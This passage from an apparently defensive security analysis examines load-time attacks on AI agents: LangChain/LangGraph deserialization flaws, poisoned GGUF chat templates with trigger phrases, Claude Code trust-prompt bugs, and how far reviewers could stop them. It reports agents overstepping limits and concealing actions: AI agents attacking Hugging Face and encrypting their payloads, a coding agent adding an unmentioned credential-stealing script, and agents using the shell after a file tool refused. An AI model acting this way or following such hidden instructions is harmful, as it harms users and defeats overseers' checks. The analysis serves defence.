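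Another problem with the JSON loader emerged in June. Porat's report of June 11 said it could not lead to code execution, but five days later the CVE Program's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) recorded that an attacker who altered a stored checkpoint might be able to run code through the loader. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' explanation that LangGraph's own saving code had not relied on the dangerous feature since the move to msgpack. The loader had kept the feature, and removing it affected only some checkpoints from before October 2025.

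Three of these five flaws were in fallbacks or in code for older data. Keras had a similar problem when it ignored safe mode for its older file format. A developer who checks only the format an agent normally writes can miss other formats that its loader still accepts.

### Is write access already a disaster?

The maintainers consider the msgpack flaw a secondary problem. In GitHub's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), they argue that an attacker must first be able to change stored checkpoints, and that in most deployments this "already implies a serious incident". They knew of no attacks and no practical way to carry one out in existing deployments. They made the same argument about CVE-2026-48775. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also listed no exploitation as of March 6 but rated the potential technical impact as "total", according to the CVE Program's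 *CVE-2026-28277* (2026).

The maintainers have a good point about likelihood, but the flaw still makes such an incident much worse, as their own advisory acknowledges. An attacker who can only change data might add a false message to an agent's history. That message affects the outside world only if it influences the model and the resulting tool call passes any checks the agent has. With unsafe loading, an attacker with a leaked database password can bypass the model and those checks and take over the agent by running code inside its process, where the code can use the agent's credentials and reach the same systems.

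An attacker also doesn't always need write access. With CVE-2025-64439, an attacker could have the application save the malicious data, and Porat's attack never changed the database. The maintainers' statement that no practical route existed was reasonable in March for users who had installed the December update, but it was wrong for a server that met Porat's conditions and still had the old SQLite component.

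### A fix that developers have to switch on

The March update alone does not fix the msgpack flaw, because the new loader still rebuilds unrecognised types by default and only logs a warning. To block these types, developers have to set the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to true or supply their own list of permitted types.

In strict mode, the loader accepts a built-in set of safe types, such as dates and decimal numbers. LangGraph adds the types the developer declared when defining the agent's state, so many applications need no hand-written list. Some storage components don't support this automatic addition, and a custom unpacking function can bypass the checks.

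LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), released on November 14, kept the permissive default but advises developers of new applications to restrict it. LangChain has reason to move slowly, because a stricter default could stop an existing agent from restoring part of its state mid-conversation. PyTorch faced a similar problem with old model files and also warned users before changing its default.

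LangGraph warns developers that it will block an unregistered type "in a future version", but the warning would not stop an attack. It also appears for harmless types. In *How to register type in langgraph*, a post on LangChain's forum, a user named sog asked how to get rid of the warning for a class in their own project. They had tried to allow the class with an environment variable that, according to a reply, LangGraph doesn't have. Developers who regularly see the warning for their own classes may well stop reading it.

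### When a model's output becomes an object

A flaw in LangChain itself, CVE-2025-68664, let an attacker plant a malicious record through the model. Cyata (2025), the security company where Porat then worked, published the details in December 2025. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

LangChain saves each of its objects as a dictionary (a set of named values) with a reserved key that marks it as an object. Ordinary data can contain the same key, by accident or because an attacker put it there. The saving code should escape such data, which means marking it as ordinary so that the loader doesn't treat it as an object. LangChain's code didn't do this for two and a half years, so its loader could load outside data as one of LangChain's own objects.

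An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page.
2. The model follows them and produces a reply with the reserved key in one of its structured fields, which accompany the text.
3. LangChain saves the reply as part of its normal work, for example in a message history.
4. LangChain loads the saved data and builds the object that it describes.

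The first two steps of the attack are prompt injection, and the rest depends only on LangChain's code. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) lists twelve affected uses of the library, including message histories, caches and event streaming, and identifies the fields of a model's response as the most common route. An application could be vulnerable even if it loaded only data it had saved itself.

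The loader accepted only classes from approved packages, so an attacker could not call arbitrary functions. But the loader also replaced references to environment variables with their values, which might be passwords or API keys. Porat found an approved class that contacted a web address as soon as LangChain created an instance of it. An attacker could use the malicious data to set the address and include a secret in the request, and so steal the secret without seeing any of the agent's replies.

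Porat also looked for a way to run arbitrary code but did not find one that worked through loading alone. One approved class could hold a Jinja template, which could run Python if the application later rendered it.

This makes CVE-2025-68664 a borderline case of load-time compromise. The confirmed attacks use LangChain's own code rather than the attacker's, much as the first malicious dataset at Hugging Face made a worker read its own secrets, and the malicious data begins as model output. But the theft happens while LangChain loads the data, inside the loading process and with its permissions. This is best understood as an output-stage attack that becomes a load-time attack when the software reads the output back.

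The LangGraph flaws have lower severity scores, from 6.6 to 7.4, although several can give an attacker full control of the server. The scores also account for how easy a flaw is to reach. An attacker can exploit CVE-2025-68664 without an account or database access, and needs only a way to influence what the model writes.

LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of its core library. These versions escape the reserved key, accept fewer classes by default, block Jinja templates, and no longer fill in secrets unless a developer allows it. PyPA's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026) describes two gaps that researchers later found. Older functions still accepted every approved class, and there was another way to avoid the escaping.

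One likely result of the newer flaws is a poisoned chat history. An attacker who can send structured data to an application could have that data stored as an assistant or system message, which the model might read on a later turn. LangChain fixed this in versions 1.3.3 and 0.3.85 and began retiring three of the older functions.

### What an output reviewer could have seen

A reviewer could in principle have stopped an attack that exploited CVE-2025-68664 through the model, because the malicious data was in the model's reply before LangChain loaded it. But the reviewer would have had to check the reply's metadata fields, where the data sits, because the text a person would normally read can be a perfectly good answer. The attack also needs no tool call, so an approval step that examines only tool calls would miss it.

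Someone who did open those fields would see a short set of names and values, perhaps including the name of a LangChain class or an environment variable, but no program or system command. LangChain saves its genuine objects in the same form, so a developer who had seen its logs might mistake the malicious entry for a routine one. The data is harmless if the application only displays it, but it can expose a password if a vulnerable version of LangChain saves and reloads it.

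A program could search every field for the reserved key if its developers knew about LangChain's internal format. But when an application streams a reply, LangChain may save and reload these fields before the reply is complete, so a check that waits for the whole reply can come too late.

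## Poisoned chat templates of November 2026: a model file that attacks through its output

In November 2026, a researcher found five model files on Hugging Face in which attackers had changed the chat template, the small program that turns a conversation into the model's input. The changed templates added instructions the user never saw. Loading the files did not run an attacker's program, so they could do harm only if the model followed those instructions and a person or an agent then acted on its output.

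### What a GGUF file contains

All five models were in GGUF, a format for language models that people run on their own computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. GGUF packs everything into one file, in this order:

1. a header, which identifies the format and its version and counts the entries that follow
2. metadata, a list of named values that describe the model's structure and its tokenizer and usually include the chat template
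3. a table giving the type, shape and position of each tensor
4. padding, then the weights themselves

A program loads the file by reading the tables and fetching the weights from the positions they list. Unlike a pickle or Keras loader, it doesn't look up functions by name.

The chat template is the only part of the model file that software executes. C++ programs such as llama.cpp fill it in with a restricted engine that doesn't use Python, so the template can't run operating-system commands as one did in the SGLang case. JFrog confirms that a malicious GGUF file will not run arbitrary code when loaded in Ollama, or in version 0.2.72 or later of llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running these models. An attacker's template still runs in these programs, but it can only produce text for the model to read.

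Ordinary templates also add text that users don't see. The one in ggml-org's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-GGUF*, a harmless model, lists the available tools and adds rules for calling them. One rule is that if no suitable function exists, the model should answer normally and not "tell the user about function calls". Hidden instructions alone are therefore not a sign of an attack.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers typically release a model's full-precision weights, which other people often convert into smaller GGUF files and publish. Anyone who converts a model this way can use ordinary file-editing tools to replace its chat template without changing the weights.

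### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

Düzgün (2026) disclosed the five models in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a report for the security project Malspark. On November 26, Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), 226,310 of these held GGUF files. Malspark fetched only the beginning and end of each file and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. A manual review then excluded security tests and research samples, leaving five malicious models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

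That is about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories, though the scan may have missed others.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by November 27. These downloads appear in the report's title as "2400+ Victims". Cornelißen (2026) rightly criticises this in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, since according to the report's own text, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

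Some of the downloads could not have triggered the attack. Mir2k uploaded its two models on November 22 and 24 with normal templates and replaced the templates on November 26. Copies downloaded before then contain a hidden program but not the instruction that leads someone to start it. But the five models had only 1,502 downloads in total at the time of the scan, and nearly all of the next day's increase came from Mir2k's models, so many of the later copies may include the changed template.

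*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy. By then the count had reached 2,807. On November 29, Cornelißen found that a copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama's public library, where its page showed 173 downloads.

### A command for the user, a script for the agent

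Mir2k's models were "uncensored" versions of existing ones, modified to refuse fewer requests. Each file contained, after the weights, a Windows program called ollie that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Ollie can steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and webcam images, and mine cryptocurrency when the machine is idle.

The new template added a message telling the model to begin every answer with one line of PowerShell, the Windows command-line language. If the user ran that line, it copied ollie out of the model file and started it.

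The account had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. Whoever controlled it may have planned to repeat the attack when those models came out.

The timdedid account published three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, promoted to people who work in security. The model's chat template behaved normally unless the user's message contained "What is", in which case it inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with a PowerShell tool to download a script from the internet and run it in a hidden window. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

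Both methods were already known. The AI security company Pillar Security had described hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and researchers had been hiding malware inside model files since at least 2021. Düzgün found no earlier report of an attacker combining the two methods or adding the trigger days after uploading the program.

### Why the hidden program stayed inert

The header and the tensor table determine where the weights end, and llama.cpp and LM Studio read nothing after that point. Ollie was in this unread part, so it did not affect how the model loaded or answered. The Safetensors loader would have rejected such a file because it requires the listed tensors to fill the file exactly.

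Reading the extra bytes would not have started ollie either. A program on a disk does nothing until other software launches it through the operating system, and a GGUF loader never does this.

The template could not start ollie because its restricted engine cannot launch programs. It could only prompt the model to write a command to start it. The attack therefore depended on the model writing the command correctly and on someone with command-line access running it.

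### How often models follow a poisoned template

Düzgün's scan shows that attackers have tried this method, but not how well it works. Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu measured its effectiveness in a laboratory. They tested 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, from seven families including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma.

Their poisoned template adds an instruction only when a trigger phrase appears. If *T* is the original template, *m* the conversation, *τ* the trigger and *π* the hidden instruction, the poisoned template *T′* produces:

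- *T′(m)* = *π* followed by *T(m)*, if the user's latest message contains *τ*
- *T′(m)* = *T(m)*, otherwise

Without the trigger phrase, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so testing its answers can't reveal the attack unless the tester happens to use the phrase.

The researchers ran each model with the normal and the poisoned template, both with and without the trigger. This let them check that neither the trigger nor the poisoned template had much effect alone. In the first experiment, the models answered 500 factual questions in each of the four conditions, and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6 percent with the normal template to 14.8 percent with the poisoned template and the trigger. In the other two conditions, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average.

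The wrong answers were hard to spot. One model was asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become. Its answer was correct without the trigger (a priest) but wrong with it (a medical doctor).

The second experiment tested whether a poisoned template could make the models include an attacker's web address in their answers. They did so in 90 percent of triggered cases when the address was in plain view, 81 percent when it was in a hidden comment, and 67 percent when it was encoded. No model included the address unless the template was poisoned and the trigger was present.

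Individual models varied widely around these averages. The largest Llama model answered almost none of the triggered questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B still got 67.6 percent right. Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit in this way, and within the Llama family the larger models were more vulnerable. They acknowledge, however, that their study doesn't establish a causal link.

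Inference engines are the programs that run models. The researchers compared four of them (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang) on only three of the study's models, although they write in the summary that the results hold across all four engines. The results differed little, which makes sense because each engine fills in the same template before the model reads anything.

### What happened to tool calls

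A poisoned template matters to an agent mainly if it can change the actions that the model requests. The researchers tested three models on two collections of simulated tasks. In AgentDojo, an agent does tasks such as banking and travel booking, and the attack succeeds if the agent also carries out the attacker's task. In Agent Security Bench, the attack succeeds if the agent uses a tool that the attacker planted.

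| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, poisoned template without trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

On AgentDojo, models completed the attacker's task in at most 0.8 percent of cases without the trigger. GPT-OSS-20B often chose the planted tool even with a normal template, so the attack accounts for only about half of its 33.5 percent rate.

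Fogel and colleagues conclude that poisoned templates "reliably hijack" tool use, which is true of Mistral-8B but not of Qwen3-8B. In nearly half of the failed AgentDojo attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model focused on the user's task, and in over a quarter it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. It rarely refused the hidden instruction outright. The other two models also received instructions with the details of the tool call already filled in, and the researchers expect that doing the same for Qwen3-8B would have raised the attack success rate considerably.

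They also tested four defences that come with the benchmarks. Three made little or no difference. The fourth, called instructional prevention, reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83.0 to 36.2 percent but left the agent unable to complete any of its ordinary tasks. All four are designed to protect the model from malicious text in its input. None checks the model's output or asks a person for approval, so the study doesn't show how often a reviewer would have stopped the attack.

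Two demonstrations with real agent software show more clearly what a reviewer would have faced. In the first, a shopping agent built with browser-use filled in a checkout form at a mock shop. As soon as the form appeared, the agent ran a line of JavaScript that sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server. It then completed the purchase as usual. This happened in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it.

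In the second, a developer asked OpenHands, a coding agent, to make a web application "production ready". The agent did the work but also added a line that loaded a script from the attacker's address. It didn't mention this line when it explained its changes. When someone later opened the application, the script stole login credentials from their browser.

### Who should deal with a poisoned template?

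Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They published the completed security scan for one of these models, and it showed no warning. The scanners look for malware and unsafe deserialization, and the template contained neither.

The researchers had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its platform, and LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Hugging Face had a point, since templates are meant to add text to the model's input. But few users would think to read a template before starting a chat, and some would not know the file contained one. A hub is in a much better position to compare a template with the original developer's version.

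### Where a reviewer could have stopped the attack

The table follows the two November attacks through the nine steps from file to tool call set out at the start.

| Step | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4. Fetch the file, load it, model ready | Ollie arrives with the file but does not run | Nothing unusual happens |
| 5. Template filled in | The template adds its instruction to every conversation | The template adds its instruction if the message contains "What is" |
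| 6. First token | The model may begin its reply with the command | The model may start to request a PowerShell tool call |
| 7. Output review | The command is visible in the reply | The command is visible in the requested call |
| 8. Human approval | There is no tool call to approve | A person can reject the call, if the agent asks |
| 9. Action | The user runs the command by hand | The agent downloads and runs the script |

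Both attacks could fail at step 6 if the model ignored the instruction or wrote an unusable command. After that, someone had at least one chance in each attack to see the command before it ran.

With Mir2k's models, that person was the user. The command appeared at the top of every answer, even when the question had nothing to do with computers, which should have made an experienced user suspicious. Someone less familiar with PowerShell might have taken it for a setup step. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that people copy commands from a model into a command line every day. An approval step for tool calls would not have helped, because the user ran the command outside the agent.

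A filter could check replies for PowerShell commands, but many people use models to get such commands. To avoid blocking useful answers, the filter would have to recognise what this line did, such as extracting a program from a model file.

The timdedid attack was easier to stop at the approval step. An agent that asked before using PowerShell would have shown the reviewer a request to download a script and run it out of sight. The request would not have revealed what the script did, but the reviewer would still have had reason to reject it, because answering a question that begins with "What is" rarely requires running a program from an unfamiliar website.

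That protection depends on the agent asking for approval and the reviewer reading the request. Cornelißen points out that the attack works only if the agent has permission to run the command, and some users give coding agents that permission in advance to avoid constant interruptions. A reviewer who approves dozens of genuine commands a day could also approve the malicious one.

The OpenHands demonstration would have been harder to catch. The malicious line was among many legitimate changes in a file that the agent was supposed to edit, and the script address it contained ended in `analytics.js`, a common name for a script that counts visitors. A reviewer would have had to read every changed line and ask why the application needed that script.

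## What output review and human approval could have seen in each case

Both November template attacks put a command into the model's output, where someone could read it before it ran. Reviewers rarely had that chance in the load-time cases. A control can prevent harm only if it acts before the harm happens and can observe its cause, and most of these cases did not meet both conditions.

Timing is the easier condition to check, because a load-time payload runs before the model has written anything that depends on the new file.

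A reviewer can observe the cause of a harm only if what they see differs between a malicious file and a harmless one. If it doesn't differ, a reviewer who rejects one in every hundred harmless requests will also reject about one in every hundred malicious ones, however skilled or attentive they are. They can stop more attacks only by refusing more requests of every kind.

The conditions apply to each harm separately, because one payload can do several things at different times. For example, a reviewer could have stopped Sleepy Pickle's false medical advice but not the malicious code that caused it.

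### The cases side by side

| Case | When the harmful step ran | What a reviewer could see beforehand | Could anyone refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle in a PyTorch checkpoint | During `torch.load`, with the unrestricted loader | The file's name and source, perhaps a scan result | Yes, by not loading the file |
| Keras and Skops flaws | While the loader rebuilt the model | For two Skops flaws, a list of harmless-looking types; otherwise the file's name, source and scan result | Yes, but the list gave no reason to |
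| Fake Llama model, Python files | When the library imported them, before it read any weights | The files themselves, if anyone opened them | Yes, unless a script had already allowed remote code |
| Hugging Face datasets | While a worker processed the upload | Nothing, because no person took part | No |
| LangGraph, forged checkpoint | While the server listed old checkpoints | Nothing | No |
| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | When LangChain reloaded a saved reply | An odd entry in the reply's metadata | Only if someone checked those fields first |
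| Claude Code, CVE-2025-59536 | When a developer started the agent in a project folder | A trust prompt that appeared too late | Not by answering the prompt |
| Mir2k template | When the user ran the command by hand | The command, at the top of every answer | Yes |
| timdedid template | When the agent called PowerShell | The requested call, if the agent asked | Yes, if the agent asked |

Someone could have refused in more of these cases than the phrase "review cannot catch it" suggests. But with the pickle, Keras, Skops and Llama files, the only way to refuse was not to load the file at all. The software never displayed a prompt to allow or deny a model file access to the machine's passwords.

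Skops came closest to giving people a useful approval step. Its list of types appeared early enough for a person to stop the load, but in two of the flaws the list didn't show what the file would do.

The Hugging Face row describes what that company could have reviewed. The attackers were AI agents run by OpenAI, so the malicious uploads began as tool calls by OpenAI's models. OpenAI could in principle have blocked the uploads through ordinary output review of those calls. Hugging Face could not depend on that review, since a person could have uploaded the same datasets.

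### A trust prompt that appeared too late

The Claude Code row concerns Anthropic's coding agent, which developers start from a command line inside a project's folder. In a new folder, it prompts them to confirm that they trust the files there. A project can include Claude Code settings that give everyone working on it the same setup, so anyone who can add files to the project can write those settings.

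*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report for Check Point, describes how such settings could run commands on a developer's machine. CVE-2025-59536 involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. A project can list the MCP servers it uses, with a command to start each one. Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before running those commands, but the project could also include two settings that approved the listed servers automatically.

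The researchers tested this with a command that opened the calculator, which appeared on top of the trust prompt before they could read the question. They then used the same flaw to get remote control of a test machine.

Answering "no" to the prompt would not have stopped the command, which had already run when the prompt appeared. Anthropic had recently rewritten the prompt to mention that MCP commands might run and to stress the risk, so its wording wasn't at fault.

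Anthropic's advisory, reprinted in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), confirms that a project's code could run before the user accepted the prompt, and attributes this to a bug in the prompt's implementation. For this to happen, the user had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists all versions before 1.0.111 as affected and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

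Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on September 3, 2025. Anthropic fixed it on September 22 and published the advisory on October 3. MCP servers now cannot start until the user approves them, even if the project's settings mark them as approved. Users with automatic updates received the fix.

An earlier flaw in the same program failed the observation condition instead. It involved hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. This time the prompt came first, and when the researchers clicked "Yes, proceed", the calculator opened with no further question. The prompt had mentioned executing files "with your permission", and Claude Code normally asked before running each shell command, so a user could reasonably have expected another question. In its advisory, reprinted in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that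 the warning "did not properly document" what accepting would allow. Anthropic made the warning clearer in response.

A third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, could expose a user's API key without running any of the attacker's code. A project's settings could send Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server instead of Anthropic's, and Claude Code began making requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the trust prompt. Like the first malicious dataset at Hugging Face, the settings file caused a trusted program to leak a secret. Anthropic fixed the flaw on December 28, 2025, by blocking all network requests until the user confirmed.

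Showing the prompt before a project can affect the tool has proved difficult. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how just checking the version of Yarn, a package manager, could run a project's code before the user accepted the prompt. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude Code read the project's permission settings before deciding whether to show the prompt.

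### Approving the load itself

An agent that loads a model during a task usually has to request the load through a tool. If a person must approve that request, they can reject it before the payload runs, so human approval can prevent a load-time attack.

A person approving a model load sees a command that names a file or repository and perhaps some options. The command looks the same whether or not someone has added a payload to the model file.

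Some requests contain clues. The reviewer can see who published the model and might be suspicious of an account created that morning. Seeing `trust_remote_code=True` or `weights_only=False` in a command is also a good reason to stop and ask why. If the command to load the fake Llama model included `trust_remote_code=True`, a reviewer who refused every command with that option would have blocked the model's Python files.

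The request a reviewer approves often doesn't show the unsafe option that lets code run during loading. A script may set that option on a line the reviewer never reads, and Flair's loading function turns off PyTorch's restricted loader by itself. One of the diffusers flaws that Zaban and Shani found needed no unusual option, and neither did the flaw in transformers' attention setting, so even a careful reviewer would have seen a normal request in those cases.

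The agent's explanation doesn't help the reviewer much either. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, notes that approval can fail when an agent gives a misleading reason for an action or spreads a dangerous task over several innocent-looking steps. A malicious model file can pass approval without either, because an honest agent that mistakes the fake Llama model for a real one will describe it to the reviewer as real.

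Truong-Le and colleagues classify human approval as containment, together with sandboxes and limited credentials, because these measures limit the damage from malicious content but don't keep it away from the agent. That is right for an attack that needs a tool call. But a payload inside the agent's process can open files and network connections directly, so requiring approval for tool calls does not contain it, though a sandbox or limited credentials still might.

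Agent security researchers have studied this kind of attack less than some others. Of the 284 attacks in the review, only 11 used malicious content in a skill (a reusable package of instructions and code for an agent) that was activated when the agent installed, loaded or updated the skill, while 33 used a tool's description to influence the agent when it chose or called the tool. The review counted attacks that researchers have described, so these figures don't measure how common the attacks are. The evidence on defences is also thin. The review found 660 explicit links between an attack and a safeguard, but researchers had tested only 278 of them, and protection was strong in 32.

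Many loads never trigger an approval request. Hugging Face's workers opened datasets as part of their normal operation, and a paused LangGraph agent may reload its saved state whatever the reviewer decides.

### Waiting for signs in later output

Reviewers may still detect a payload after it has run unseen. Altered weights can produce strange answers, and an attacker who controls an agent's process may make it request strange tool calls. A reviewer who notices can stop the agent, replace its credentials and rebuild the machine. These steps are worth taking, but they happen after the payload has run and can't undo the theft of a password during loading.

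The reviewer may also mistake the cause of what they see. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists six things that people often confuse, including executable malware in a model package, backdoored weights, poisoned memory and prompt injection. All six can leave the same record of tool calls or the same loss of data, but they need different evidence and different remedies. If an agent sent a private file to an unfamiliar address, a reviewer might blame a web page the agent had just read, clear the conversation and restart the agent. But if the cause was a malicious model file, restarting would load it again.

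If the output looks normal, the reviewer has learned very little. How much a clean record should reassure anyone depends on how often a compromised system would produce one:

odds of compromise afterwards = odds beforehand × P(clean output if compromised) ÷ P(clean output if not compromised)

Suppose an uncompromised agent always produces clean output and a compromised one does so 95 percent of the time. If the odds that an agent is compromised start at 1 to 100, seeing one clean output lowers them only to 0.95 to 100. Reading more outputs doesn't help if the payload never alters them, and a payload that only steals credentials has no need to. A strange output is much stronger evidence than a normal one, although it may have an innocent cause.

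The attacker can also influence what the reviewer reads. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (July 2026) disclosed a flaw in a library of image models. A malicious checkpoint could run code "in the context of the current process", as deserialization attacks usually do. In a typical agent, that process may hold the conversation, the tool calls awaiting approval, the text about to be logged or shown to a reviewer, and, if the model runs locally, its weights. Code running with the process's rights can generally change any of these.

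Trail of Bits' demonstrations confirm this for the model itself. Nobody has reported that the fake Llama payload or the July datasets falsified a reviewer's records, so the argument that a compromised process could do so is based on how processes work rather than on a known attack. Even so, a reviewer can't tell from a compromised process's log alone whether the log is accurate.

If the agent uses a provider's model over the internet, a payload in the agent's process cannot alter the weights on the provider's machines, but it can still alter the text that the agent sends to the model, or the reply before anyone reads it.

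### Logs kept outside the loading process

Records that other systems keep are more trustworthy. An operating system can log each program that starts, a cluster can log requests made with its credentials, and a cloud provider can log the use of temporary keys. Code confined to one container usually can't rewrite these logs. An attacker who takes over the whole machine may be able to alter the logs stored on it, but not copies already sent elsewhere.

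Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion through this kind of record. A language model separated real signals from routine noise in the company's security data, and several signals together revealed the compromise. The model was examining traces of events that had already happened, so this was not output review, which checks what a model writes or requests before it takes effect.

Elastic recommends watching for a worker that unexpectedly starts a command shell or a download program, for software collecting credentials, and for unusual requests that use those credentials. It warns that a payload's commands may appear in the logs under a legitimate service account. The first malicious dataset would have been even harder to spot, because the worker opened a file and returned some rows as usual, and a rule about unexpected programs would not have matched that activity.

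Logs also record actions only after they happen, so they are more useful for stopping slow attacks than fast ones. The agents at Hugging Face needed almost 13 hours to spread from one worker to several clusters, so a fast response could have prevented most of the damage, though not the theft of the first passwords. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". A response within minutes would probably still be too late to stop the fake Llama payload, which only had to read some settings and upload a file.

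Logs help investigators work out what happened after an attack, but they may be incomplete. Hugging Face, quoted in Schneier on Security, said it matched the agents' recovered logs with its own records from the dataset workers. The agents had encrypted many of their payloads. Investigators deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines, after commercial models had refused to process the attack data. The company's own records alone would presumably have given a much less complete account.

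### Reading the file before loading it

A person who examines a file before any software loads it can meet both conditions, because they are early enough and are looking at what will run. The fake Llama campaign was an easy case because, according to ThreatRoundup, the account's Python files included `configuration_evil.py` and `modeling_evil.py`.

Human review works here because reviewers check the files before the model produces any output, so it would work equally well for a program with no AI in it. Someone who says "our reviewers would have caught that" may be right, but they need to say whether those reviewers read files or outputs.

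Reading the file first can also fail. The reviewer has to examine the version that will run, so ThreatRoundup recommends pinning the exact revision as well as reading the Python. Truong-Le and colleagues describe tools that behave well during inspection and change after deployment. The reviewer also has to find all the code. With the flaw in transformers' attention setting, the code was in a second repository named in the first one's configuration.

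People also have to recognise which files can run code. Donenfeld and Vanunu say developers tend to treat a project's configuration as metadata, so they examine it less closely than the program itself. They advise checking folders such as `.claude/` and `.vscode/` before opening a project. This is practical for a developer who downloads a new project once a week, but not for a server that receives thousands of datasets or an agent that reloads its saved state with every message.

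### How far the claim holds

Once software starts loading a malicious file, neither output review nor approval of tool calls can prevent what the payload does during the load. They can prevent later harm only if it depends on an output or tool call that someone checks outside the payload's control. It is therefore too broad to say that output review cannot catch load-time payloads.

A reviewer who can refuse a load before it starts can stop an attack if there is some sign of danger. An unfamiliar publisher or a risky option in the command may be enough. A reviewer can also refuse every load, or every load from outside an approved list, without detecting anything. Either policy stops attacks from unlisted sources but also blocks harmless files.

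In LangChain's CVE-2025-68664, the clearest exception among the cases, output review could have stopped a load-time attack. The malicious data appeared in a model's reply before it was written to a file, so a program could have caught it by checking every field of the reply before LangChain saved and reloaded it.

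## How an agent's privileges determine the damage

The harm an unstopped load-time payload can do depends on the rights it inherits from the loading process. A plain model server needs only the rights to read the weights, use a graphics processor, and receive and return text. According to Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Securing the AI Agent*, an attacker can mainly gain expensive computing time and a chance to steal or tamper with models from a model server left open to the internet. Agents also connect to tools that read files, query databases and run commands. A coding agent may have a shell, a cloud account and long-lived tokens for source repositories, and an office assistant may have access to someone's email.

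The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle purchasing, with broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool the agent uses gets all the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent. Nobody would have considered the tool sensitive, and the same is true of most model files and datasets.

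### Tool checks and operating-system limits

An output-stage attack has to go through the agent's tools. If the agent has no email tool, the model can't call one, and if the file tool blocks writes outside a project folder, a request to write elsewhere fails. A load-time payload calls the operating system directly instead of using the agent's tools, so only the limits on the process apply to it.

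*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that an agent's surrounding software limits the damage, since an agent without write authority cannot delete protected data on its own. This is true of a backdoored model, which can act only through its tools. A load-time payload, however, can delete the data if the process it runs in has write access, even if none of the agent's tools provide it.

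| Limit | Output-stage attack | Load-time payload |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no email tool | The model can't request an email through a tool | The payload can send email if it finds a working credential and a network route |
| The file tool checks paths | The check applies to that tool | No effect |
| A person approves tool calls | The person can refuse | No effect on what the payload does itself |
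| An operating-system sandbox | Applies to tools that run inside it | Applies if the loading process runs inside it |
| A token that can only read | Applies | Applies, unless the payload finds a better token |

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested where the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI enforce their limits. Even in Gemini CLI's least restrictive mode, its file tool refused to write outside the project folder. But in all five runs with a real model, the model used the shell to write the file there, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Where the agents had web-fetching tools, those tools also checked addresses that a shell command could reach freely.

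These results show that the difference between the two kinds of attack is smaller for some agents. If an agent has an unrestricted shell and never asks for approval, an output-stage attack can reach almost everything a load-time payload can. The difference is greatest when an agent has a few narrow tools but runs under a powerful account. For example, a calendar assistant might look harmless from its list of tools but run under an account that can also deploy software.

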